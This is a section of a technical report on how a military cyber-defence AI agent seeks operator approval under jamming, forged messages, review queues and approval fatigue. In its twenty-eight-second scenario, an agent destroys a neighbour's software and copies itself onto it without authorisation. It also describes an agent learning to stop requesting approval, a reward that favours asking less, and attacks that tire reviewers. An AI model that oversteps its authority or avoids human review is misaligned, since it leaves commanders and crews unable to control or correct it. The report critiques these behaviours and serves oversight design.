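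Pugh's suggestion is reasonable, but war pushes the estimates in different directions. Real attacks are probably more common, so more alarms are real, and a successful attack does more damage. Both are reasons to let the agent act sooner. But the crew also depends more on the computers that the agent might disconnect. In the worked example, the minimum confidence at which isolating the computer is better than doing nothing rises from 11% when the vehicle is waiting at the roadside to 52% when the crew is receiving orders through the computer. If a successful attack would also do twice as much damage, the minimum falls to 26%.

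A single setting that makes the agent bolder in wartime would therefore be wrong for some actions. During a crisis, it might be right to let the agent disable accounts more readily but restrict what it can do to radios. Cumulative limits also matter most in the Army's scenario, because successive waves of attacks could lead the agent to cause many small interruptions.

A commander or crew member should decide when the crisis begins and switch the agent to its wider powers. If the agent judges this from network traffic, an attacker can create the traffic that triggers the switch.

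### Pre-authorisation as an order

Pre-authorisation is a commander's decision, and it works best as a short written order. For instance, a commander might permit the agent on one vehicle to disconnect any computer except the battle management system if the agent puts the chance of a real attack at 50% or higher. The agent must reconnect the computer after ten minutes and may use this permission at most three times. The permission ends at 18:00 or when the vehicle returns to camp, whichever comes first.

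The scope specifies the action, the computers and the cumulative limit. A permission to "take all necessary measures" has no such scope, because the agent would decide what is necessary. Engineers can check whether a commander has understood the scope by describing a few incidents and asking which actions the permission would allow. The scope cannot exceed the commander's authority. A vehicle commander may be able to give up one of the vehicle's computers for ten minutes, but cannot allow the agent to disable an account that the whole brigade uses.

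Conditions have to be facts that the agent can check and malware cannot easily fake. A location from a compromised navigation system is a poor condition, and so is a time from a clock that the intruder can change. A physical switch that the crew sets to "combat" is better. The order should also specify what happens if the agent cannot tell whether a condition holds, and the cautious choice is to let the permission lapse.

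Deciding when a permission should expire is harder. If it expires while the vehicle is out of radio range, the agent will need approval again when only the crew can give it. A permission with no end date may remain in force after the mission, the software or the enemy has changed. One solution is to set a fixed period that covers the planned mission and a reserve for delays, and to end the permission early after events such as a software update or a repair that changes the network.

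### Rules of engagement and the US directive on autonomous weapons

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when and how a military may use force. In the NATO group's design, they govern destructive actions, which the agent may take only on its own computer. The group counts quarantining a program as destructive, although a unit can usually release the program later, so the rules can cover reversible actions.

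This rule limits where the agent acts, but the effects of its actions may spread further. If the agent deletes a program on its own computer, a weapon that depends on the program may stop working. The rule also makes it harder to deal with malware on another computer, because the agent would have to ask the agent there to remove it, and that agent should apply its own permissions. Rules written for people often rely on judgement, so somebody has to translate them into conditions that an agent can calculate, and a military lawyer should check the result.

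The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it does not determine which cyber-defence actions need approval. For weapons, it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve every shot. Many autonomous weapons need the agreement of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

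One exemption from that senior review covers systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks that are time-critical or arrive in overwhelming numbers, provided that an operator supervises the system and its targets are objects, not people. The department thus accepts supervision instead of approval when a defence has to be fast. The same reasoning could support supervised cyber defence, but the analogy is imperfect because a cyber-defence agent acts on equipment that its own side is using, whereas an interceptor is aimed at an incoming missile. A false alarm by the agent may therefore deprive the crew of a radio, while one in missile defence may waste an interceptor.

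The scope of the exclusion is also unclear. A weapon system that carries a cyber-defence agent is still a weapon system. If the agent could change how the weapon selects or engages targets, lawyers would have to consider whether the agent counts as a modification that needs a new review.

The directive may soon change or may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. Anyone relying on the exclusion should check whether the current version still contains it.

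CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. It would include any agent inside the military whose actions can lead to killing or destruction. Read literally, that could include a cyber-defence agent that can disable an air-defence system, although the argument is about software that commands drones and other weapons.

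The memorandum also ordered a policy, within the same 90 days, on how agencies govern AI in national security systems. This may matter more for cyber defence, because those systems include many military networks. The memorandum calls for military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An agent supervised over a working link would meet this definition, but one on a vehicle whose communications are jammed probably would not, unless the crew can monitor and correct it.

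The principles in NATO's 2021 AI strategy include appropriate interaction between people and machines and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The British defence ministry's 2022 AI policy calls for human involvement, suited to the context, in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Neither document specifies which cyber-defence actions need approval, so each force has to draw up its own table.

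### Where the unit's own network ends

An armed force can disconnect a computer on its own network without anyone else's consent, though it must still respect privacy and safety rules. Entering someone else's computer without permission is a crime in many countries. If the computer is in another state, the intrusion may also violate that state's sovereignty, though governments disagree about when it does. A state may have a legal basis for the intrusion, such as self-defence against an armed attack. In wartime, the law of armed conflict requires it to distinguish military targets from civilian ones.

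An agent is badly placed to make these judgements. Attackers often work through hijacked computers, so the address the agent sees may belong to a hospital or a company in a neutral country. Only people with the legal authority and access to the relevant intelligence should decide whether to act there. The ownership test therefore prohibits the action, and the operator cannot approve it.

The boundary depends on whose computer the action changes, which is not always obvious:

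- Blocking an intruder's address at the unit's own firewall changes only the unit's equipment.
- A decoy file that secretly runs code when an intruder opens it elsewhere acts on another computer, even though the agent planted it at home.
- The service equipment that infected the vehicle in the NATO group's scenario might belong to a contractor. The agent could refuse the connection, but it would need the owner's permission to clean the equipment.
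- A server on a shared network may belong to an ally, so the allies have to agree beforehand on what each other's agents may do to it.

### Who answers for the result

An agent cannot bear responsibility, so an order that permits an action should name the person who does. The commander answers for granting the permission and for its limits. The engineers answer for the estimates and tests on which the commander relied, and operators answer for the decisions that the agent referred to them. If the agent acts within its permission when it isolates a computer, and the radios fail because of an unknown dependency on that computer, the commander may have acted reasonably on a wrong map of the network. To establish whether that happened, investigators need a record of the permission in force, the estimates the agent used and who supplied them.

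US principles support the same conclusion. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and the directive reproduces them. They state that personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI, and that people must be able to deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The principles cover the department's AI in general, while the directive applies them to weapons.

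Principles do not ensure that anyone monitors a system. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the US Government Accountability Office, which surveyed one official from each of ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, although the department's guidelines encourage this. The ten were a small sample of more than 300 projects, some were at an early stage, and they included tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance, so the result is weak evidence about cyber defence in particular. Even so, before signing a permission for supervised actions, a commander should ask for the supervisor's name and hours of duty.

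## Asking an operator when communications are unreliable

When an action needs approval, an agent on a vehicle usually has to ask for it by radio. An enemy can jam the radio, delay the messages or forge them. Designers therefore have to decide before the mission how the agent asks, how it checks an answer, and what it does if none comes.

### The exchange with the control node

Kott and colleagues illustrate the exchange with the example of a suspicious application running in a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can watch it safely.

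1. The agent sends the control node a question, such as whether to delete the application or do something else.
2. The control node replies with a command, for instance to uninstall the application, and the agent authenticates the reply, which means checking who sent it.
3. The agent checks whether it can carry out the command, for example whether it has the necessary permissions.
4. It answers "will do", or "cannot do" with a reason.
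5. If it can obey, it draws up a plan, checks which services depend on the application, and carries the plan out.
6. It reports success, or failure with a reason.

If the control node does not reply, the agent makes a local decision. Kott and colleagues do not specify how long it should wait or what it may decide.

The agent promises to act before it looks for dependencies, so it may discover only afterwards that the radio software needs the application. By then the operator expects a routine removal and may have turned to something else. It would be safer to plan first and to allow a third answer, such as "can do, but this will also stop the radio". That could take another round of messages, so when it has time, the agent should look for dependencies before it asks and include them in its original question.

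### A human operator as one stage among several

In the workshop report by Kott and colleagues, Benjamin Blakely and Paul Théron propose a longer procedure, in which asking a person is one of several ways to reach a decision. In simplified form, the agent works through these stages until one of them produces an acceptable decision:

1. It compares the situation with patterns learned before deployment.
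2. It uses machine learning on board to weigh the current state against past actions and their results, if it has enough power and time.
3. It asks a human operator, if it has a link to one and enough time.
4. It uses game theory to look a few moves ahead and searches for an action that is likely enough to serve the mission.
5. It enters a fail-safe state that people chose before deployment.

A separate review component checks every proposed decision. If it rejects one, the agent moves on to the next stage.

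Under this procedure, whether the agent asks a person depends mainly on how confident it is, and much less on the harm the action could do. An agent that recognises a familiar attack could shut down a weapon at the first stage without asking anyone. The review component can prevent this if designers make it reject every action that needs approval until a valid approval arrives. It has to apply the same rule at the fourth stage, or the agent could ask for permission, get no reply, and then choose the same action on its own. Blakely and Théron leave the criteria for accepting a decision to further research.

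The agent also asks for help before running its look-ahead search, so the operator may receive a question with no worked-out options. If the agent ran the search while waiting for a reply, it would have a better fallback if none arrived.

Blakely and Théron consider five options for the fail-safe state: doing nothing, accepting an action that is less certain to be safe or effective, shutting down, returning home and self-destructing. They conclude that no single option suits every mission. Accepting a less certain action is an odd fail-safe, because the agent would take more risk just after every other method has failed.

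*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes a similar problem with software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals for a research group. An assistant often had to either judge for itself whether its user would arrive on time or ask the user, who might not answer. Waiting for an answer could delay the whole team, but deciding alone risked a mistake. At first, each assistant made a single, rigid choice between the two, and this failed dramatically.

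Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice with a sequence planned in advance. For instance, an assistant could try to decide, postpone the meeting to gain time, and then ask the user. The assistants worked this way for over six months and made many thousands of such decisions. In cyber defence, a holding action gains time in the same way. Planning the whole sequence matters there too, because one ten-minute isolation may disturb a crew less than five short ones. But malware does far more harm than a late meeting, and the assistants did not have to reach users through jamming.

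*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests using such sequences for modern AI agents. The models behind these sequences would have to allow for uncertain results, actions that are hard to reverse, limited permissions and people who are unavailable, all of which a military cyber-defence agent faces.

### Twenty-eight seconds

The scenario in which an agent called Blue-17 overwrites its neighbour comes from *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019).

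| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | Malware enters the device, and Blue-17 does not notice |
| 0.2 s | The malware starts to operate, and Blue-17 detects it |
| 0.22 s | Blue-17 asks the control node for instructions |
| 3 s | With no answer, Blue-17 asks two neighbouring agents |
| 5 s | Both neighbours receive the question |
| 10 s | Blue-17 stops waiting for them |
| 12 s | Blue-17 blocks or diverts the malware's communications |
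| 23 s | A reply from one neighbour, Blue-23, arrives with an invalid signature |
| 28 s | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's software |
| 28.3 s | Blue-17 replaces it with a copy of itself |

De Lucia and colleagues state that the durations only illustrate the flow of events, so the scenario is not evidence that three seconds is a sensible wait or that an agent could contain malware in twelve seconds. It still helps in working out what such a timeline would mean for human oversight.

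The control node has 2.8 seconds to answer. If a message takes two seconds in each direction, even an instant answer arrives too late. Even with no delay, a person would have less than three seconds to notice the question, read it and decide, whereas the analysts in Microsoft's trial needed about two minutes for each email. Normally, only an automated control node could meet this deadline. The neighbouring agents cannot replace a person, because they have no authority to approve anything. They can confirm that they have seen the same malware, but if they run the same software they may make the same mistakes.

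Waiting also gives the malware time. Almost 12 seconds pass between detection and containment. If attackers need 60 seconds on average, as in the worked example, about 18% of attacks would finish in that time. Blue-17 could have diverted the malware's traffic immediately and kept it diverted while asking for instructions.

Blue-17's action at 12 seconds is otherwise reasonable. It had asked an analyst to confirm a destructive action, but nobody had answered. Since its own assessment was uncertain, it moves the malware into a honeypot, a decoy environment where it can observe the attacker. A rule requiring it to refer doubtful cases to an analyst would not have helped, because it had already done so.

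The attack on Blue-23 is much harder to justify. Blue-17 destroys software on another device without asking the control node, although the architecture confines destructive actions to the agent's own computer. Blue-17's evidence is a late reply with an invalid signature. Interference may have damaged the message, or Blue-23's key may be out of date. The enemy may also have sent the message in Blue-23's name, in which case Blue-23 could be healthy. Malware that had taken over Blue-23 might have been able to sign correctly with the genuine key. If agents treat a bad signature as proof of compromise, an enemy can make them destroy each other by sending badly signed messages.

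Blue-17 could instead have ignored Blue-23's messages, warned other agents and saved the question for the control node. Similarly, elsewhere in the architecture Kott and colleagues describe, agents that discover a compromised system warn each other not to trust its data and agree on a recovery plan. They also suggest requiring several devices to consent before an agent copies itself to a new one. Jamming would probably make those devices unreachable and so prevent the copying, which is the right result when the evidence is this weak.

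### Finding out why nobody has answered

The agent may get no reply because jamming blocked its question, the answer was lost, or the duty officer is away or still reading. Malware on the radio could also let ordinary traffic through and drop only the agent's messages. Kott warns that interfering with communications may be one of the first things sophisticated malware does.

Automatic receipts would help the agent tell some of these cases apart. The control node could send one when the question arrives and another when a person opens it. Scerri and colleagues point out that an assistant that asks by email may be unable to tell whether the user has read the message. A receipt confirms that the question got through, so the agent can wait for the rest of the review window. If no receipt arrives within the usual time, the agent gains little by waiting longer. The agent has to authenticate receipts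 as well as answers, because an enemy could forge a receipt to keep it waiting.

### Choosing the default on silence

When the time for an answer runs out, the agent can follow one of four defaults.

- Keep waiting. This is right when a mistake would be irreversible or when the agent lacks information that it cannot do without. In their workshop report, Kott and colleagues give the example of satellite data for aiming a missile over the horizon, for which no default is possible.
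- Hold. The agent keeps a holding action in force, ideally one that it took when it asked. The crew loses whatever the action interrupts.
- Take the least harmful action that might still work. This limits the damage if the alarm is false, but may not stop a real attack.
- Take the top-ranked action. This makes full use of the agent's estimates, but the operator might have known that one of them was wrong.

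The next table compares the defaults in the worked example, where restoring the file is the least harmful action and isolating the computer is the top-ranked one. The agent waits six seconds before falling back on either. The holding action is also isolation, and it lasts as long as an ordinary isolation. In the last column, an enemy has learned to trigger false alarms, so only 20% of alarms are real. The figures are expected losses, all calculated from invented inputs.

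| What happens | 70% of alarms are real | 20% of alarms are real |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer arrives after three seconds | 26.0 | 7.4 |
| No answer, and the agent keeps waiting | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| No answer, and the agent restores the file | 45.8 | 15.2 |
| No answer, and the agent isolates the computer | 34.9 | 24.2 |
| The agent isolates at once while asking, and nobody answers | 29.1 | 22.6 |

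Holding is the best default when most alarms are real, so it suits systems with a reliable detector. When most alarms are false, restoring the file is best, and isolation does more harm than doing nothing. Systems on which an enemy can easily trigger alarms should therefore default to the least harmful action.

A holding action also needs a default for when its timer runs out. If the agent then reconnects the computer although nobody has dealt with the malware, the attack can resume and the crew has gone without the computer for nothing. If every real attack then succeeds, the expected loss is 90 (70 from the attack and 20 from the isolation), compared with 70 if the agent had done nothing. The agent should use the time to scan the computer, and reconnect it only if the evidence points to a false alarm or the crew decides that it needs the computer. The agent can still ask people on board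 during jamming.

An enemy who can jam the link can exploit all four defaults. Jamming removes the human from the decision if the agent may act without approval when it gets no reply, and disables the defence if the agent must wait. In the example, jamming an agent that keeps waiting increases the mission's losses by 44 units compared with a prompt answer. If the agent instead isolates the computer when it gets no reply, the increase is only 9 units when most alarms are real, but 17 when most are false. Much of that damage comes from the agent's own actions.

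The best compromise is to leave the agent's permissions unchanged when the operator is silent, as the time test already requires. If the agent may restore files but needs approval to isolate computers, the mission loses about 20 units to jamming when most alarms are real and 8 when most are false. The enemy still gains from jamming, but cannot use it to unlock more drastic actions.

A failed link can be evidence of an attack, but the agent should not use it to reach the minimum confidence for an action. Suppose that the link fails in 80% of real attacks and 20% of false alarms. A failure then raises the chance that an alarm is real from 70% to about 90%. However, if the enemy jams the whole area all day, the link fails equally often in both cases and the chance stays at 70%. An enemy who knows that the agent reasons like this can also jam the link to make a false alarm more convincing.

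### The danger of transmitting

Each message the vehicle sends may help the enemy locate it. In the exchange with the control node, the vehicle has to transmit three times: the question, "will do" and the final report. When the unit must limit its emissions, the agent can leave out "will do" and postpone the report, so that it sends only the question.

A vehicle keeping radio silence can still receive messages. In the workshop report by Kott and colleagues, a one-way order is enough to start some of the agent's routines. If analysts discover a new kind of malware, headquarters could broadcast permission to isolate any computer infected with it, without waiting for a vehicle to ask. The report also links the agent's autonomy to the emission rules in force, so a commander who orders radio silence needs to know that the agent can no longer ask headquarters for approval.

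De Lucia and colleagues try to make the question harder to detect. Their agent encrypts it, splits it into many small segments, mixes these with ordinary traffic and sends them by different routes. The control node's address also changes according to a rule shared by all the agents. But splitting a message makes it less likely to arrive complete. If it consists of 20 segments, each with a 95% chance of arriving, the whole message gets through only 36% of the time. Spare segments would improve those odds but require more transmissions. The agent also can't hide segments in ordinary traffic during radio silence, because there is none.

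*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows, in a mathematical model, that adding limited communication can make an AI system defer to a human less often. In the model, the two have the same goal but different information, and the AI can either let the human switch it off or avoid this. More communication never worsens the expected result if both play optimally, even when it reduces deference. The model assumes perfectly rational people, so it does not predict how a cyber-defence agent would behave, but it is a reason to make approval a fixed rule instead of relying on the agent to defer whenever it judges that useful.

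### Forged, late and conflicting answers

An agent that obeys a forged approval lets the enemy use its powers. A forged order to stop can be just as useful to an attacker, so the agent has to authenticate every order, including those that only restrict it. The crew should also have a physical switch that works without the radio.

How well authentication works depends on who holds the keys. One method Kott and colleagues consider for simple devices is to give each a random selection of keys from a large pool, and two devices then communicate with a key they share. If each device holds 30 keys from a pool of 1,000, any two have about a 60% chance of sharing at least one. This needs little computing power, but it does not prove who sent a message, because other devices hold the same key. An enemy who captures one vehicle also obtains 3% of the keys. Approvals should instead carry a signature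 that only the control node or a particular officer can produce.

Even a valid signature does not prove that the sender's computer is sound. Kott and colleagues suggest using a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that records which software a computer loads. They point out that the chip does this only at start-up and does not detect attacks on software already running.

An enemy could also record a genuine approval and replay it during another incident. To prevent this, the agent can put a new random number in each question and accept only answers that repeat it. It can also measure the delay from sending the question on its own clock. The reply in the 28-second scenario instead carries a timestamp, which is useful only if both clocks agree. An enemy who interferes with satellite navigation may disturb those clocks.

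If an operator's approval arrives late, it should lapse, because the situation may have changed since the agent asked. A late refusal is still a reason to reconnect the computer if the agent has isolated it in the meantime. But if the agent has found important new evidence since it asked, such as the same malware on a second computer, it should keep the first computer isolated for the moment and send the operator the new evidence.

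Genuine orders can also contradict each other. Suppose an analyst at headquarters orders the agent to isolate a computer and the vehicle's crew orders it not to. Both could be right, because the attack may be real and the crew may still be unable to spare the computer. If the agent obeyed the more senior person, it would ignore what the other one knows. It is better to settle beforehand who decides what. For example, the analyst could judge whether the alarm is real, while the vehicle commander decides whether the vehicle can do without the computer. If the orders still conflict, the agent should choose the action that is easier to reverse and inform both people.

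Messages may arrive out of sequence, so each order needs a number that shows which is newer. When one headquarters hands over to another, the agent needs to know when to stop obeying the old one. If an authentic order requires an action the agent is never allowed to take, the agent should answer "cannot do" and explain why.

### What the agent reports when the link returns

In De Lucia and colleagues' design, the agent stores a compressed record of attacks and of how well its responses worked. It uploads the record once power and bandwidth are less scarce, mainly so that other agents can learn from it. Operators need some of this information sooner. The agent's first message should list the measures still in force, what each of them interrupts, and which ones need a decision. A fuller record can follow:

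- The alarm and the evidence for it.
- The question, and when the agent sent it.
- Every receipt and answer, including those that the agent rejected.
- The permission in force and the default that the agent followed.
- The action and its measured effects.

One of the rejected answers may have been a genuine refusal signed with an outdated key. Without a record of it, investigators would conclude that the operator had never replied.

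Many reports may arrive together. If 20 vehicles return to camp with five open questions each, and an analyst needs two minutes per question, the last question waits more than three hours. The analyst should begin with the measures still depriving a crew of something it needs. The agent's restrictions should stay in place until a person changes them, because a renewed link does not mean that anyone has approved what the agent did.

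The record also has to survive the mission. Kott and colleagues note in their workshop report that military devices may have so little storage that they delete useful data before they return. Designers should therefore reserve space for records of decisions made without an operator's answer. De Lucia and colleagues propose splitting stored information among many devices, so that an enemy who captures a few cannot reconstruct it. But if reconstruction requires every piece, losing one device destroys the record, so several complete, encrypted copies would be safer.

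Kott and colleagues also warn that Blue-17 should not learn that requests to the control node are usually fruitless and stop making them. An agent that learns by trial and error could easily do this, because a request sent over a jammed link takes time and brings no benefit. An enemy could cause this by jamming the link for a week.

A poorly chosen reward can have the same effect. The architecture includes a simple demonstration agent whose reward depends partly on the ratio of justified to false calls for help. With nine justified calls and three false ones, this ratio is 3. If the agent stops asking in doubtful cases and makes six justified calls and one false one, the ratio rises to 6, although the agent no longer asks for help with three real attacks.

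Designers can let the agent learn how long answers usually take, but the agent should not be able to change the rules on when it must ask. The users of the office assistants wanted a similar guarantee, and Scerri and colleagues added fixed constraints that let a user require an assistant to hand over particular decisions.

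## Designing the operator's review and checking that it works

Even when the agent's request and the operator's answer both arrive in time, the operator may approve a countermeasure that does more harm than good. The request may have left out something important, or the operator may have approved it without reading it. Designers can address the first problem by specifying what every request must contain, but they have to test operators to find out how common the second is.

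### What a request has to contain

Many approval requests show a command but not its consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the prompt showed a command without its effects. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. A request on a vehicle would have the same fault if it showed a firewall rule but not that the rule blocks the radio.

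The information an operator needs may also lie outside the proposed action, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. Whether the crew can spare a radio, for instance, depends on whether the agent has already switched off the other one. A complete request therefore has these parts:

- The proposed action, its target and its duration, in words that the reader uses.
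- The time left to answer, and the default on silence.
- The evidence, and the chance that the alarm is real.
- The best few options, always including doing nothing, with ranges for the cost, risk and time to effect of each.
- How to undo each option.
- The facts that would change the order.
- The countermeasures already in force.

The evidence should separate what the agent observed from background information. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a working security operations centre. A Windows computer had contacted a harmless lookup service that some data-stealing malware also uses. As documentation, the alert linked to a web page about a sample of such malware. The assistant reported the sample as if it were on the computer, although it had written in its draft that it found no matching activity there. The analyst closed the case as benign. A crew member with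 a few seconds to decide would probably have believed the assistant.

Operators also need more options than approving or rejecting an action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on AI agents' permissions, recommends letting users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach, and making actions' consequences and reversibility clearer. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), one Amazon service lets the operator change an action's details before it runs. A similar option would let a vehicle commander approve isolating a computer for ten minutes instead of thirty.

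It is less clear how best to show the agent's confidence. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) finds few studies of how such signals affect analysts' decisions to escalate an alert. Technical explanations can also fail. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* describes a trial in Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), a British defence ministry research programme that ended in March 2025. The engineering company BMT and its partner Mind Foundry asked people who work on cyber incidents to judge explanations of why a group of agents had acted. The participants could work out the reasons from the context, but they struggled with negative scores from a method that assigns each input a share of the decision.

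The participants were more positive when an explanation matched their own idea of what should matter, which is a reason for caution because such an explanation can still be wrong. Explanations became more important when the participants disagreed with the agent. BMT concluded that explanations must be timely and fit the reader's role and the mission.

### A request for the worked example

Suppose the commander allows the agent to isolate the computer that receives the crew's orders, but wants it to ask the crew first. The agent finds the changed system file and displays the following request (all numbers are invented).

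| Part of the request | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Disconnect the orders computer for 30 minutes? You would lose orders and the map. |
| Time left | 6 seconds |
| Without an answer | The agent disconnects the computer. |
| Evidence | A system file changed at 14:02, and no update was due. The agent has found no changes on other computers. |
| Chance of a real attack | 70% (50% to 80%) |
| What would change the order | Restoring the file is better if you need this computer now, or if the chance of a real attack is below 39%. |
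| Already in force | No other countermeasures |

| Option | Expected loss | Cost | Risk | Time to effect | Chance of stopping a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect (reconnecting takes seconds) | 29 | 15 (5 to 40) | 5 (0 to 5) | 2 s (1 to 4) | 87% (75% to 93%) |
| Restore the file (the agent keeps a copy) | 43 | 2 (1 to 4) | 1 (0 to 2) | 20 s (12 to 45) | 43% (14% to 65%) |
| Do nothing | 70 | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |

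A crew can't be expected to know what a loss of 15 units means, so the question names what they would lose.

The full request has more than 150 words and numbers, which take roughly 40 seconds to read at a normal speed of about 240 words a minute. The review window is only six seconds, enough to read 24 words with no time left to think. The full request is useful when the attacker needs half an hour, or when the agent has already disconnected the computer as a holding action and an analyst is deciding whether to keep it disconnected.

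For the 60-second attacker, the agent should ask the crew only for the fact it lacks: "Do you need the orders computer in the next 30 minutes?" If they need it, the agent restores the file. Otherwise, it disconnects the computer. The question takes about three seconds to read, and the answer is worth waiting about four seconds for. A better solution is a switch that the crew sets to "needed" whenever orders start to arrive, so that the agent has the answer before an alarm.

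### Too many requests

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) uses a simulation with 73 attacks over two days to compare the time needed to review every alert with the time needed to clean up after an agent that nobody reviews. In the automatic version, a language model isolated anything it judged malicious with at least 80% confidence, closed the alerts it judged benign and left the rest to people.

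| | People review every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |
| Median time to contain an attack | 28.7 min | 8.9 min |
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |

The model was faster but contained about half as many attacks, partly because it closed some real ones as benign. It also took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless targets such as an engineer working during an incident. Requiring 95% confidence reduced the wrongful actions only to 1.3 out of 14. The simulation also models the human review delays, so it does not show how quickly or accurately real analysts work. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous AI decisions in security-critical work.

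Reviewing 76 requests at two minutes each takes about two and a half hours in total, but a long queue can still form because requests arrive unevenly. One analyst who averages two minutes per request can answer μ = 30 an hour. If λ requests an hour arrive at random and decision times vary (exponentially, in the simplest model), the average time from a request to its answer is 1/(μ − λ) hours.

| Requests per hour | Share of time the analyst is busy | Average wait before the analyst starts | Average time to an answer |
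|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1 min | 3 min |
| 15 | 50% | 2 min | 4 min |
| 24 | 80% | 8 min | 10 min |
| 27 | 90% | 18 min | 20 min |
| 29 | 97% | 58 min | 60 min |

Against an attacker who needs 30 minutes, the review window for isolating the computer is about three minutes. One analyst can answer within that window on average only if no more than ten requests arrive an hour, which leaves the analyst idle at least two-thirds of the time. Even at ten an hour, more than a third of the answers take longer than three minutes. If a manager assigns more vehicles to this analyst because the analyst looks underused, answers will come too late, on average, to be useful. At 24 requests an hour, adding a second analyst to the same queue cuts the average wait before a review starts from eight minutes to about 23 seconds.

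Real queues will be longer than the table suggests, because one attack can set off many alarms at once. The agent can combine alarms with the same cause into one request if the request states the total effect of approving it. The display should sort requests by the time left and remove expired ones.

An enemy can also overload operators deliberately. The Singapore Consensus describes work by Google DeepMind on possible attacks that would tire reviewers into approving requests, or show them summaries that look harmless. On a military network, setting off false alarms might be enough to overload operators. Each operator should therefore have a maximum number of requests per hour. Above that limit, the agent should take the action it takes by default when an operator doesn't respond, and warn the commander that review has stopped working.

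### Approval by habit

Operators may stop reading requests well before the queue becomes too long. Research from the early 2010s found that few people paid attention to permission screens, and that people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. Recent studies of AI agents find similar behaviour among users, though mostly among software developers and consumers.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the excessive ones and 94.1% of the necessary ones. They took 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action. That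 is longer than the six-second window, even though the prompts were in plain language and concerned everyday matters.

Another group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, each of which could allow the action, prohibit it or ask for approval. This reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but overall the group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions. It chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that these rules referred to it. Fewer requests therefore did not lead to more careful review, though the experiment cannot be used to determine why. Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment. The excessive actions were mild, too. Excluding an unrequested phone call to the airport, which most people approved, lowers the first group's approval rate from 40% to 32%.

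The result matters to commanders who write pre-authorisations, because an order that requires approval for everything leaves every decision to an operator with much less time than the commander had. Participants also felt equally in control under all the arrangements, so asking operators whether they feel in control is a poor way to check whether they actually are.

Reviewers may approve more out of habit as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. From the least to the most experienced tenth of their reviews, the share they approved rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code could also explain this shift. The study checked by comparing the shift across agents for 108 reviewers who had dealt with at least two, but this cannot rule out that all the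 agents improved together.

Anthropic gives more direct evidence from Claude Code, its programming agent. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people who keep clicking "approve" eventually stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure proves little by itself because, as the company acknowledges, most of the commands are probably safe. Hyrax reports a test in which people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

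Anthropic used these comparisons to justify replacing human approval with its own classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The test also involved programming, where a mistake seldom endangers the person who approves it. A crew whose own radio is at stake might pay closer attention. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% within one session is large enough that a military unit should test its own operators before assuming they would do better.

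Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. They may reject a plan just to have it improved, but they evidently read it. This suggests that a cyber-defence agent could ask once about a whole response plan instead of about each step. The approval must then apply only to that exact plan, and the agent must ask again if the planner changes a later step. Requests for drastic actions should also look different from routine ones.

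The agent should never treat a long series of approvals as permission to stop asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference.

### Trusting a wrong recommendation

An operator who reads the request carefully may still accept a bad recommendation because it comes from the agent. Psychologists call this automation bias. Bono measured it in Microsoft's trial by planting two wrong verdicts in each analyst's queue of emails.

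| Planted error | Missed by analysts who saw the verdict | Missed by analysts without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent called a malicious email harmless | 46% | 17% |
| The agent called a harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% |

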